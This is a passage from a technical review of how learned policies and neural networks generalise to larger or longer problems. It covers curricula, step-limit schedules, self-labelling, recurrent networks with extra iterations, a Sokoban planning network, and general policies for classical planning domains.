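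The learner in these proofs picks any network that fits the training data, or one at random from all that do. Henry and colleagues also trained transformers with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. They kept only the runs that fitted the training data perfectly. As predicted, slightly longer strings often made up for having far fewer examples, and more complex rules needed both longer strings and more of them. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bound suggests. The results also fit the shortest-path experiments of Tong and colleagues, where adding about 1% of slightly longer paths had a large effect. However, the constants in the bound are too large for it to give a usable training length for a real network.

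### How well the theories predict experiments

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories, including C-RASP, with actual training results. They trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. For each task they tried three network sizes, nine ways of encoding positions and five random seeds. They counted a task as a success if any single network stayed above 90% accuracy, adjusted for guessing, at every size.

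Predictions based on C-RASP were the most accurate, with 13 of 16 correct. Those based on the other theories were correct on between 5 and 10 tasks. But the networks failed to generalise on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure every time would also have been correct on 10.

C-RASP's three errors are more informative than its total of 13 correct predictions out of 16. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks directly at each size up to 256. Eight of the 13 correct predictions were of failure on tasks that the networks couldn't learn at size 256 even with direct training, so those failures may have little to do with the move from small inputs to large ones. The networks learned seven of the 16 tasks at every size, and all three errors were on these tasks. C-RASP predicted failure on a task where the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and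 reports what came next, but some networks trained on small inputs generalised to size 256. It predicted success on two tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth, but no network generalised.

C-RASP treats attention as a plain average over earlier positions, but real attention can pick out a particular symbol, which explains the first error. The theory also leaves out how positions are encoded and how training proceeds. No single position encoding worked on every task. On one bracket task that C-RASP predicted correctly, only one of the five seeds in one of the 27 set-ups succeeded. A developer can use C-RASP as a rough guide to which tasks are promising, but should still train several networks and choose among them by testing on larger instances.

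### Mixed sizes or a growing grid

The theories mostly support including larger cases in training, but a policy that never succeeds on those cases may learn nothing from them. A curriculum avoids this by adding larger cases only as the policy improves. The simplest alternative is to mix all the sizes from the start.

In *Scaling Up Without Fading Out*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025) compared a curriculum with mixed-size training in reinforcement learning for simulated drones on grids. The curriculum starts on 5×5 grids and enlarges the grid after a set number of consecutive successes, with one failure resetting the count. In the mixed version, each training run uses a random grid size from the same range.

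When training used grids of up to 15×15, the mixed version's success rate dropped noticeably partway through, while the curriculum's improved steadily. Both policies still did well on new 20×20 grids, where routes averaged 21.4 steps for the mixed version and 19.8 for the curriculum. In another experiment, with training limited to 12×12, the curriculum learned faster and had the higher success rate on 20×20 grids.

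In the largest test, on 25×25 grids, the policy guided a search program that could try several routes before choosing one. The search succeeded more often and examined fewer states with the curriculum-trained policy. On a harder task where the drone also had to scan targets, the search solved over 90% of cases but took more time and examined more states than Fast Downward, a conventional planner. These results show that the policy is useful for guiding search on 25×25 grids, but they don't show that it can solve them without search.

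The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order either, because a curriculum also changes how many training runs the policy gets at each size. A fair control would use the same runs in random order. Jeon and colleagues also gave their network the distance and direction from each cell to the goal. In a simple navigation task, a policy that heads towards the goal works on a grid of any size, so this input may account for much of the success on larger grids.

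### Chaining short problems into longer ones

Longer training problems are often scarce, but researchers can sometimes build them from short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) links school-level word problems from the GSM8K collection so that the answer to one supplies a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy the wallet determines the number of pages in a letter. The language model receives the whole chain at once and gets a reward only if the final answer is right.

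The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 steps on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this curriculum with three other schedules that used the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of chains solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
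| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Random mix of one to five | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 2.2 |

The random mix made the model worse at chains of two or more. It used the same lengths as the curriculum in about the same proportions, so the order of training evidently mattered here. This is better evidence for a curriculum than the drone experiments provide, although Motwani and colleagues do not explain why the mix did so much harm.

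Motwani and colleagues prove that the curriculum reduces the number of runs needed in a simplified model of training. If every step succeeds half the time, only one run in 1,024 gets ten steps right and earns a reward. The other runs give almost no information about what to improve. Without the curriculum, the number of runs needed for each useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The curriculum makes the earlier steps reliable before it adds a new one, so the reward depends mainly on the newest step, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the length.

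The proof assumes that training on shorter chains does not improve the skill needed at the next step, so each new length has to be learned separately. The proof therefore explains why a curriculum reaches a given length sooner, but gives no reason to expect good performance on chains longer than those used in training.

The gains beyond five problems are small. The curriculum-trained model solved 3.5% of chains of six and 2.2% of chains of eight. If it solved each problem in a chain as reliably as a single problem, it would solve 47% of chains of five and 30% of chains of eight. The model evidently still lacks some of what it needs for long chains, such as keeping track of earlier answers. However, with up to 128 attempts per chain, it did much better on six to eight problems than the original model, so the training did more than increase the frequency of solutions the original model could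 already produce.

Long examples may also take more work to produce than short ones. In another experiment with a fixed total number of examples, Motwani and colleagues used somewhat more short chains and fewer long ones. The model reached about the same accuracy but needed more training computation.

### Raising the step limit during training

A developer can also let the policy take more steps per attempt during training, without changing the tasks. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) tested this with web agents, language models that click, type and search on websites. In each round of training, the agent attempts a set of tasks and then learns to imitate its own successful attempts.

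In early tests, an agent limited to 5 steps learned quickly but later tended to stop too soon, even when allowed many more steps. An agent allowed 20 steps learned slowly. Its successful runs included much random clicking and going back, and training reinforced these actions along with the useful ones. Shen and colleagues therefore began with a limit of 10 steps and raised it to 30 during training. The table shows success rates on two collections of web tasks for agents based on a model with 12 billion parameters.

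| Step limit during training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps per task left the agent worse than it was without further training, and it began exploring aimlessly. With a rising limit, the agent first learned to finish tasks in fewer steps, then began to search more and back out of dead ends once the limit allowed it.

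How fast the limit should rise is less clear. Shen and colleagues compared a schedule that reached 30 steps within a few rounds with one that added one step per round. After ten rounds, the fast schedule had a success rate of 32.3% and the slow one 29.5%. The slow schedule had only reached about 20 steps by that point. The test also had just 62 tasks, so the difference is less than two tasks.

The trained agent still made characteristic mistakes. When an action failed, it often went back to the search engine and started again instead of fixing the problem on the site, sometimes repeatedly within one task. Another task asked for a software project from 2022, and the agent submitted one even after noting that it was from 2021.

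As in Pan's test, a higher step limit does not make the task longer. Most WebArena tasks take about six steps, and the tests that compared schedules allowed at most 30, which was also the highest limit in training. These tests show that raising the limit during training teaches an agent to use extra steps better, but they do not show whether it can complete tasks that need more than 30.

### Letting a network label its own larger cases

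In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had the network solve the larger training cases itself, so that an expert didn't have to. They began with correct answers for small cases. In each round, the network solved new cases slightly larger than any it had trained on, and its answers became training data for the next round. This works as long as the network is usually right on cases one size above its training range.

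| Task | Sizes with correct answers supplied | Size reached | Answers filtered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, lowest digit first | 1–16 digits | 100 digits | No filter |
| Copying a string of digits | 1–10 digits | 120 digits | No filter |
| Addition, usual order | 1–10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and agreement |
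| Shortest path in a maze without loops | 1–9 moves | About 30 moves | Agreement |

These networks are not zero-shot at the larger sizes, because they trained on every size along the way, but they had no correct answers for the larger cases. A later section describes delivery routing's own methods for training at the target size without solutions.

The method fails when wrong answers enter the training data faster than the network improves. In the reversed-addition experiments, accuracy at the next length was usually lower than the accuracy of the answers the network had just trained on, so errors in one round tend to cause more in the next. Without a filter, accuracy on usual-order addition and the maze task collapsed after several rounds. Multiplication made little progress, with only 13.7% of 6 × 6-digit products correct after seven rounds.

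Lee and colleagues used two filters that don't require knowing the right answer. The first discards any answer much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because wrong answers to larger problems are often too short, for example when the network has skipped a step. The second compares answers from several networks trained with different random seeds and keeps an answer only if most of them agree. On 5-digit by 6-digit multiplication, five networks were right 31% of the time on average, but answers on which at least four agreed were right 93% of the time. With both filters, the networks reached 9 × 9-digit multiplication in 31 rounds, and a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19.

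Agreement between networks filters out mistakes that differ from one network to another, but networks that have all learned the same wrong rule from the same small cases will agree on the same wrong answer. A direct check is safer where one exists. In a maze without loops, an answer is the shortest path if every move is legal, no point occurs twice and the last point is the goal. Checking this takes far less work than finding the path, and it would catch a wrong answer even if every network gave it.

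## Giving a policy more computation and memory on larger cases

Better training data can't help a network that does too little computation to solve a larger case. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same number of processing steps on a 201×201 maze as on a 9×9 one. It can also run out of memory if the larger case requires it to keep track of more than its internal state can hold.

### Why a fixed number of layers limits size

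A convolutional network has the same kind of limit as a graph neural network, where information travels one edge per round. Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) point out in *NeuralSolver* that with filters three cells wide, information moves one cell per layer. A network with 30 layers therefore can't take account of an exit 50 cells away when it picks its first move.

Attention can connect distant cells in one layer, but working out a long path still takes many steps, because the network has to link each stretch of a winding corridor to the next. Linking stretches in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes fewer steps, but no known method can follow corridors of every length with a fixed number of layers. The next section describes a similar limit in learned planning policies.

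Each layer of an ordinary network has its own trained weights, so developers can't simply add layers after training. A recurrent network avoids this problem by applying one block of layers repeatedly. In the networks described here, the block processes the whole maze at each iteration, so the number of iterations doesn't depend on the length of the input. A developer can train the network with 30 iterations and run it for 3,000 on a larger maze.

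### Running longer on larger mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* by training networks on 9×9 mazes and testing them on 13×13 ones. The networks received an image of the maze and marked the pixels on the shortest path, and an answer counted only if every pixel was right. With 20 iterations, the number used in training, the recurrent networks solved about half of the larger mazes. Five more iterations raised this to over 70%.

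A second task was to compute, for every position in a string of bits, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Here too, recurrent networks solved over 90% of longer strings when they ran for more iterations. Ordinary networks deep enough for each output to depend on just as much of the input did far worse, so using more of the input does not explain the whole gain.

Too many iterations, however, could destroy an answer that the network had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), who called this *overthinking* in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, made two changes to prevent it:

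- **Recall** feeds the original maze into the block at every iteration, together with the block's previous output. Without recall, the network has only its own processed version of the maze, and it can't repair any damage to that version.
- **Progressive loss** trains the block to improve partial solutions. The network runs for a random number of iterations, and training then treats the result as a new starting point and adjusts the weights only for the iterations that follow. This discourages behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as an operation that only happens in the fifth one.

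With both changes, networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. The full method also solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

On the bit-string task, Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 32-bit strings with at most 30 iterations and tested it on 512-bit strings. Each iteration has five layers, so information moves at most about five bits per iteration. After 30 iterations, the last output cannot depend on roughly the first 350 bits, and a network of this design needs at least about 100 iterations to solve the task reliably. Their network solved 97% of the 512-bit strings after about 200 iterations.

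Recall also lets the network recover from damage to its internal state. When the researchers erased that state after 50 iterations, the network solved the maze again. When they swapped in the state from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input.

Results can vary greatly between training runs. Esteves and colleagues trained the network of Bansal and colleagues with ten random seeds. Its accuracy on the larger mazes averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of 27 points, which is about what one failed run in ten would produce. Their own network, which uses learned gates to control how much of its internal state each iteration overwrites, solved every maze in all ten runs.

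Esteves and colleagues also turned the maze solver into a policy. Their network takes the maximum of each feature over the whole image and chooses one of four moves, instead of marking a path. After training on a curriculum of mazes 7 to 15 pixels wide, it chose the correct next move in every test maze 129 pixels wide. An adapted version of the earlier network was right 74% of the time. Both figures are the best accuracy at any iteration, and a developer using the policy would not know in advance which iteration that is.

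### Same-sized mazes with different properties

A network that can solve larger mazes than it was trained on can still fail on small mazes of a different kind. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and colleagues' trained network on new kinds of maze. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at each size up to 99×99. But its training mazes always started at a dead end and had no loops. When the start could be anywhere, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell quickly as the researchers added loops, and running the network beyond 30 iterations did not help.

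The network's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it had learned something close to *dead-end filling*, a simple method that blocks off every dead end other than the start and exit, and repeats this until none remain. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the solution. A loop has no dead ends, so it stays in the answer, and the network's answers contained such loops. Across 143,000 mazes with the start at a dead end, the network's output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including the mistakes. The network differs from dead-end filling in that dead-end filling also works when the start is not at a dead end.

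Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks generalised less well to larger mazes. By contrast, adding dense graphs to the training data had repaired all the graph-search networks of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi. The results may differ because loops require a harder method. Dead-end filling needs only a cell's immediate neighbours, while choosing between two routes around a loop requires comparing their lengths. A developer who adds variety to the training data should therefore measure its effect on larger cases separately.

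### Planning and pacing in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy trained by reinforcement learning on 10×10 levels with four boxes. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each move, and their memory carries over to the next move.

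The researchers trained linear readouts to predict, from the network's internal state, which way a box would leave each square. These readouts predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When the researchers edited the internal state to change a prediction, the network's move changed to match in about half of cases. The internal state therefore contains a plan that influences what the network does.

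Extra computation can improve the plan. Showing the network the opening position for six extra steps before it could move raised its success rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 extra steps lowered it slightly. In levels the network solved only with the extra steps, it tended to push the first box too early without them.

The network also gains time to compute by walking in circles. Early in a level, it often returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing*. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and giving the network six extra computation steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. Training can therefore produce a policy that takes more time when needed, even if the designer gives it no explicit way to do so.

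To use the network on larger levels, the researchers had to replace its last part, which accepted only 10×10 levels. They read a suggested move from every square and combined the suggestions into one choice. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels (13%) with both sides longer than ten squares, compared with 45% of the levels in the same collection that were no larger than its training levels. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels.

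In simple zigzag levels of n by n squares, the network succeeded up to n = 15 and failed from n = 16, however many extra steps it had. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests why. They found that the network stores its plan in grids of numbers, each associated with a direction. A high value on a square in a "down" grid, for example, means that a box there will go down. Of the network's 96 grids, 59 hold parts of the plan. Clearing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37.

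Small filters extend the plan a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these values back along the path, erasing routes that lead nowhere. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The shorter route usually wins because it connects first.

When the researchers multiplied the weights of these filters by 1.4, the network solved a 40×40 level. They explain that stronger filters keep longer paths stable. The original filters were probably too weak to sustain a long plan, which would also explain why extra time didn't help in the zigzag levels. But one solved level shows only that the change can work, and it may make the network worse on other levels.

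### More computation in reinforcement learning

Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that longer tasks can require extra computation per decision. They treat a policy as a computer program of limited length and count the steps it takes to choose an action. When the state's description has length n, one group of policies may use up to g(n) steps and another on the order of t(n), where g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). For example, g(n) could be n² and t(n) could be n³.

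For any such pair, there is a decision problem that some policy in the second group solves optimally, while every policy in the first group does arbitrarily worse. There is also a goal-reaching problem where the best policy in the first group is optimal on every training task but arbitrarily bad on infinitely many longer ones, so you can't tell from its training results that it has too little computation. The theorems prove only that such problems exist, not whether a particular routing or warehouse task is one of them.

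Ghugare and colleagues tested a recurrent block that mixes its old memory with newly computed values at each step. They compared it with an ordinary network of similar size and with an equally deep residual network (one with shortcuts between layers) that had about five times as many weights. In one task, a policy practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid and was then tested on moving them between diagonally opposite quarters. On longer tasks of this kind, the recurrent policy always did better than the ordinary network and usually better than the residual one. The gain from extra recurrent steps often peaked at five per decision.

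These tests concern the horizon, since the grid stays the same size. The policies used a fixed number of steps per decision, so the results favour recurrent designs but don't show that running a trained policy for longer helps on harder tasks.

In another experiment, on why the extra steps help, a policy with one step per decision collected training data, and a second policy with five steps per decision learned from the same data. The second policy did much better, so most of the benefit came from being able to represent a better policy rather than from collecting better data.

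Ghugare and colleagues also measured how much a five-step policy would lose by temporarily switching to one step. The loss was largest in the first half of a run and fell towards zero near the end, when most boxes were in place. This fits the Sokoban network's tendency to pace early. A policy that adjusts its computation to each situation could save time on easy moves, but they did not build one.

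### External memory for fixed-memory models

Extra iterations do not help if the network has nowhere to store what it computes. *State-space models*, such as Mamba, read a sequence one item at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. This lets them process long sequences with fewer computing resources than transformers, but it also limits how many different answers they can give.

Addition illustrates the limit found by Malach and colleagues. After reading the two numbers, a model with b bits of memory is in one of at most 2^b states, so it can't reliably produce more than 2^b different answers. Two n-digit numbers have almost 2 × 10^n possible sums, so a model with 1,000 bits must fail on most sums well before 400 digits. Writing out its reasoning doesn't help, because everything it writes after reading the problem depends on that same state. A single exchange with an outside tool doesn't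 help either. But a model with a million bits doesn't reach the limit until around 300,000 digits, so the limit can't explain its failures on 20-digit sums.

Repeated tool use removes the limit. Malach and colleagues prove that it lets a fixed-memory model learn any task that a computer program can solve, at every length, given suitable training data. The external memory serves as the tape of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time. The model only has to learn what to do for each combination of machine state and symbol, and long problems use the same combinations as short ones.

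In the arithmetic experiments, the tool let the model move pointers along the text and read the symbol under each pointer. Mamba, trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by a single digit, had perfect accuracy on 1,000-digit numbers. A transformer's memory grows with the input, but with the same tool it reached only 79% at 20 digits, so enough memory does not guarantee that a model will learn a rule that works at every length.

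On the Tower of Hanoi, the best of ten Mamba training runs generalised from eight disks to twelve with 49% accuracy. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, so an average of one wrong move in about 5,700 would be enough to cause this many failures, and the learned rule may still have been correct.

The arithmetic models imitated every step of a known algorithm, but developers often don't have one. Malach and colleagues therefore also tested a coding task in which a model had to pass a missing variable through a chain of files. Training examples had up to 16 files, and some came from an existing coding agent instead of a fixed procedure. The transformer did better on small projects. Mamba did better on projects larger than those in training if it had learned to edit and rerun the code repeatedly. It failed on large projects if it had learned to read everything first and then make all the changes at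 once. A later section discusses how longer written reasoning affects language models.

### Choosing the number of iterations

The number of iterations should depend on the longest chain of steps in a case, which may grow faster than the case's width. Bansal and colleagues used 2,000 iterations on a 201×201 maze and 20,000 on an 801×801 maze, which is about four times as wide. A developer can estimate the number of iterations needed by running the network on validation cases of several sizes, all larger than the training cases, and recording the iteration at which accuracy stops rising for each size.

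More iterations help only if the larger case needs more steps of the same kind. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find which nodes of a graph are reachable from a starting node. The best group of networks reached 92% accuracy on graphs of the training size with longer paths, but networks that had mastered the training sizes failed completely on larger graphs. If accuracy stays low at every number of iterations, the developer should look for another cause, such as attention spread over too many items.

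Accuracy should also be measured well beyond the planned number of iterations, because it can fall suddenly. In one addition test by Viakhirev and colleagues, it fell from 95% after 32 iterations to 5% after 128. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports a similar peak and decline for a small recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles. A version of the network that kept a weighted summary of all earlier iterations continued to improve over the same range.

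In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced a loss of accuracy with extra iterations to how the networks were trained. Their transformers applied one block repeatedly to track a machine that changes state with each input symbol. With 32 symbols, the networks were always right after 32 iterations, but only 61% of the time after 33 and 22% after 64. Training had always scored the last answer at the iteration where it first appeared, so the networks were never trained to keep it.

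Checking one randomly chosen position in each training example raised accuracy after 64 iterations to 99.8%, because answers from early positions then had to last until the check. Varying the number of iterations in training also helped, raising accuracy to 97.9% in one version. But the version with random positions, though better at keeping its answers, did worse on longer inputs. On 64 symbols, twice the training length, it scored 83% after 96 iterations, compared with 93% for the version with varied iterations.

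For a single case, where the right answer is unknown, a developer can check whether the network's state is settling. Viakhirev and colleagues prove a simple condition for this. Let δ be the size of the next change in the state, and μ the distance from the current state to the nearest one that gives a different answer. If all future changes add up to less than μ, the answer cannot change. When each change is at most r times the one before, with r below one, their sum is at most

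δ / (1 − r)

With δ = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the state can move at most 0.1 further. An answer that has stayed the same for many iterations is weaker evidence, because the state may still be moving. If it moves 0.01 per iteration towards a boundary 5 units away, the answer changes only after about 500 iterations.

Settling doesn't show that the answer is right, since a network can settle on a wrong one. In the tests of Knutson and colleagues, the maze network gave correct answers even though its state usually ended up alternating between two points. A program that waits for the changes to become small would never stop in those cases. Settling is also the wrong goal when each iteration is meant to advance a process, as *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) notes for cellular automata, grids whose cells all update at every step.

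Automatic stopping rules often end computation too early. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found this with a rule for transformers that reuse their layers. In *RecurTrace* (2026), two rules that penalise extra iterations always stopped after the first iteration when researchers added them to an already trained network.

Stopping parts of a case separately is even riskier. Zhou and colleagues took a maze network trained to avoid overthinking and froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its correct answer first appeared. The network then solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved all 32 when they waited four more iterations before freezing each pixel. The pixels' answers had become correct before their internal states were ready for the rest of the network to use.

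## Representing planning problems so that one policy covers every size

Extra computation helps only if the policy's description of the problem contains the information it needs, in a form that still works when there are more objects. Researchers often study such descriptions in classical planning, where all problems in a family use the same small vocabulary.

A planning *domain* defines relations and action types. In Blocksworld, the relations include on(x, y), clear(x) and holding(x). Each action type has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. To lift block x off block y, for example, the robot's hand must be empty, x must be on y, and x must be clear. Afterwards the hand is holding x, and y is clear. An *instance* adds a list of objects, a starting state and a goal. A state is the set of facts currently true, such as on(A,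 B), and the goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

A *general policy* solves every instance of a domain. It can do this by comparing the states that the legal actions lead to and choosing between them using properties that exist at every problem size. Instructions such as "lift block 7" wouldn't work, because another instance may have no block 7.

### A policy that clears a block under any tower

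*Learning General Policies From Examples* gives a two-rule policy for Blocksworld problems where the goal is to clear a block A. The rules use only the number n of blocks above A and whether the hand is holding a block.

1. If the hand is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block so that n decreases.
2. If the hand is holding a block, put it down so that n stays the same.

Suppose the hand starts empty. The top block of A's tower is always clear, so rule 1 has a legal move, which lowers n by one. The table always has room, so rule 2 also has a legal move, which never raises n. Rule 2 can't apply twice in a row because it empties the hand, so the policy alternates between the rules until n reaches zero. This takes n pick-ups and n − 1 put-downs, or five actions for three blocks and 5,999 for 3,000. The argument doesn't depend on the number of blocks or the arrangement of the other towers,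 so the policy is correct for every instance.

If rule 2 also allowed n to change, the policy would no longer work, because it could put the block back on the tower and pick it up again forever. The paper describes a way to rule out such loops for every problem size by examining only the rules. In the correct version, no rule raises n, so n can change only a finite number of times. While n stays the same, only rule 2 can apply, and it can only empty the hand, so the state of the hand can't keep changing either.

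### Learning rules from example plans

To learn rules of this kind, the researchers start with a planner's solutions to small instances. They also generate a large pool of candidate features, sometimes more than 200,000, by combining the domain's relations. An algorithm then looks for a small set of simple features that meets three conditions:

- Every step in the example plans changes at least one of the features.
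- The features distinguish these steps from steps known to be bad.
- The features distinguish goal states from other states.

Each example step, described in terms of the chosen features, becomes a rule. The researchers then run the resulting policy on the training instances. If it reaches a state that no rule covers, the planner supplies a step to add to the examples. If it reaches a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached, the step that led there counts as bad. The algorithm chooses features so that the rules always pass the check against loops.

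In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls from one room to another. The method learned four rules from a single 19-step plan, and these rules solved all 30 larger test instances. It found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and 14 of those 20 needed only one example plan. Of the 14 domains where it failed, three timed out. In the other 11, at least one step in the example plans changed none of the features in the pool.

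Passing the check rules out loops, but the policy can still reach a state that no rule covers. For example, the Blocksworld policy that went from ten blocks to 45 needed help from a small search in up to about 5% of the states in an instance. The learned policy for Childsnack, the sandwich domain, solved only 42% of the larger instances. A policy for 7×7 Sokoban levels with one box needed 50 rules to solve eight levels, and the researchers describe it as highly overfit. Being sure that learned rules work at every size still requires a proof, as in the block-clearing example. A proof is feasible when there are only a few readable rules.

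### Learning from relations with a graph network

Graph neural networks don't need a list of candidate features. In *ASNets*, an early design for planning, each action and each possible fact has its own small module. The network connects each action to the facts in its preconditions and effects, and modules of the same type share weights.

Many later networks keep a vector for each object instead. In each round, every true fact sends a message to the objects it mentions. For on(A, B), a small network specific to the relation "on" takes the vectors of A and B and computes a message for each. The full network then combines the messages sent to each object and uses the result to update that object's vector. It receives the goal as additional facts.

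*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, first published in 2023, used reinforcement learning to train networks of this kind with 30 rounds. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next state. In the results below, it always moved to the most probable state it had not yet visited, for up to 10,000 steps.

| Domain | Training sizes | Test sizes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
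| Blocksworld, one tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 23 of 23 |
| Gripper | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 20 of 20 |
| Miconic (operating a lift) | Up to 8 floors and 5 passengers | Up to 59 floors and 29 passengers | 30 of 30 |
| Visitall | Up to 9 cells | 16–100 cells | 24 of 24 |
| Reward (collecting items in a grid) | Grids 3–10 cells wide | Grids 15–25 cells wide | 12 of 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | Up to 4 nuts and 6 spanners | Up to 12 nuts and 24 spanners | 15 of 22 |
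| Logistics | Smaller state spaces | Larger state spaces, up to 4 cities and 6 packages | 8 of 22 |

The researchers argue that most of the failures have little to do with the learning algorithm. They tested this by finding the cause of failure in individual domains and trying to remove it.

### Distinctions that a graph network cannot make

These networks can compute only properties definable in *two-variable logic with counting*. Formulas in this logic can include phrases such as "at least three", but they have only two variables, x and y, to refer to objects. They can describe a chain of objects by reusing the variables, as in "some y is on x, and some x is on that y". But they generally can't express whether two chains from the same object end at the same place, because that requires referring to a third object. The features in the symbolic method have the same limit.

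Logistics requires such a check. Trucks carry packages within a city, and planes carry them between cities. A truck with a package should drive to the package's destination if it is in the same city, and otherwise to the airport. To choose between them, the policy must check whether two chains end at the same city. One chain leads from the package to its truck, the truck's location and that location's city, and the other leads from the package to its destination and the destination's city.

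Two cities each have an airport and one other location. Each airport has a plane and a truck carrying one package. Each package must go to the non-airport location in its own city in one state, and to the one in the other city in a second state. In both states, every package is in a truck at an airport, and its destination is a non-airport location in a city with one such truck. The network starts with identical vectors for all objects, and their surroundings match however far the messages travel, so it computes the same vectors for both states.

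The researchers first repaired this by recording in the state description whether each package is in the right city, which raised coverage from 36% to 91%. Training on small instances had also rewarded the shortest solutions. Finding these in Logistics is NP-hard, so a compact policy that chooses each action quickly is not expected to find them in every instance. When the researchers then rewarded a high probability of reaching the goal without going in circles instead, coverage rose to 100%.

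Solutions also became shorter. On instances where the shortest solution was known, the total length of the original policy's successful runs was 64 times that of the shortest solutions, because the policy wandered until it happened to reach the goal. The added fact reduced this ratio to 4.5, and the new training objective reduced it to 1.1.

The first repair requires someone to work out which fact is missing. The second is not always necessary. In Blocksworld, the policy trained to find shortest solutions solved every test instance, even though finding them is NP-hard there too.

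### Distant rewards and rare dead ends

In the Reward domain, the policy sometimes failed because the nearest item was too far away. With 30 rounds, the network can't measure distances of more than 30 steps, but crossing an empty 25×25 grid from corner to corner takes 48. All rounds share the same weights, so a developer could try running more of them on larger grids, as with the recurrent maze networks, but the study doesn't report such a test.

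The failures in Spanner had a different cause. A worker can only walk one way along a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten the nuts at the end. Each spanner works once, so a worker who arrives with too few can't finish. Two-variable logic can express this condition, but the policies still failed when there were more nuts or spanners than in training. The researchers suspected that training had included too few dead ends for the network to estimate their cost correctly. When they trained with exact costs instead of the network's estimates, the resulting policy solved every test instance. Exact costs can only be calculated on small training instances, and among the other domains this method worked only in Visitall.

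### Predicting states, actions or costs

What a network predicts also affects how well it generalises. Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, trained small models to predict the next state on the way to the goal. The models work with a summary of each state that has the same length for any number of objects. It counts the objects and facts with each kind of local surroundings, much like the d-patterns described earlier. At run time, a program uses the domain's true action rules to list all legal next states and picks the one whose summary is closest to the prediction.

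After training on nine Blocksworld instances with 4 to 7 blocks, the best model solved 50% of 20 instances with 9 to 17 blocks. In VisitAll, after training on grids of up to 16 cells, it solved every test grid of 24 to 121 cells. In Logistics, no learned model solved any instance with 7 to 15 goals after training on instances with 1 to 5 goals. Models that gave each object a fixed slot in the input, instead of summarising relations, solved at most 16% of the larger instances in any domain.

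Gupta and colleagues also compared their models with transformers that write out a plan as a list of actions. One of these, PlanGPT, solved none of the larger instances in the four domains. Another, trained to treat problems alike if they differ only in their object names, solved 13% in Blocksworld and 64% in VisitAll. In Gripper it solved 79%, more than the new models, for which the paper gives both 25% and 42% as the best result.

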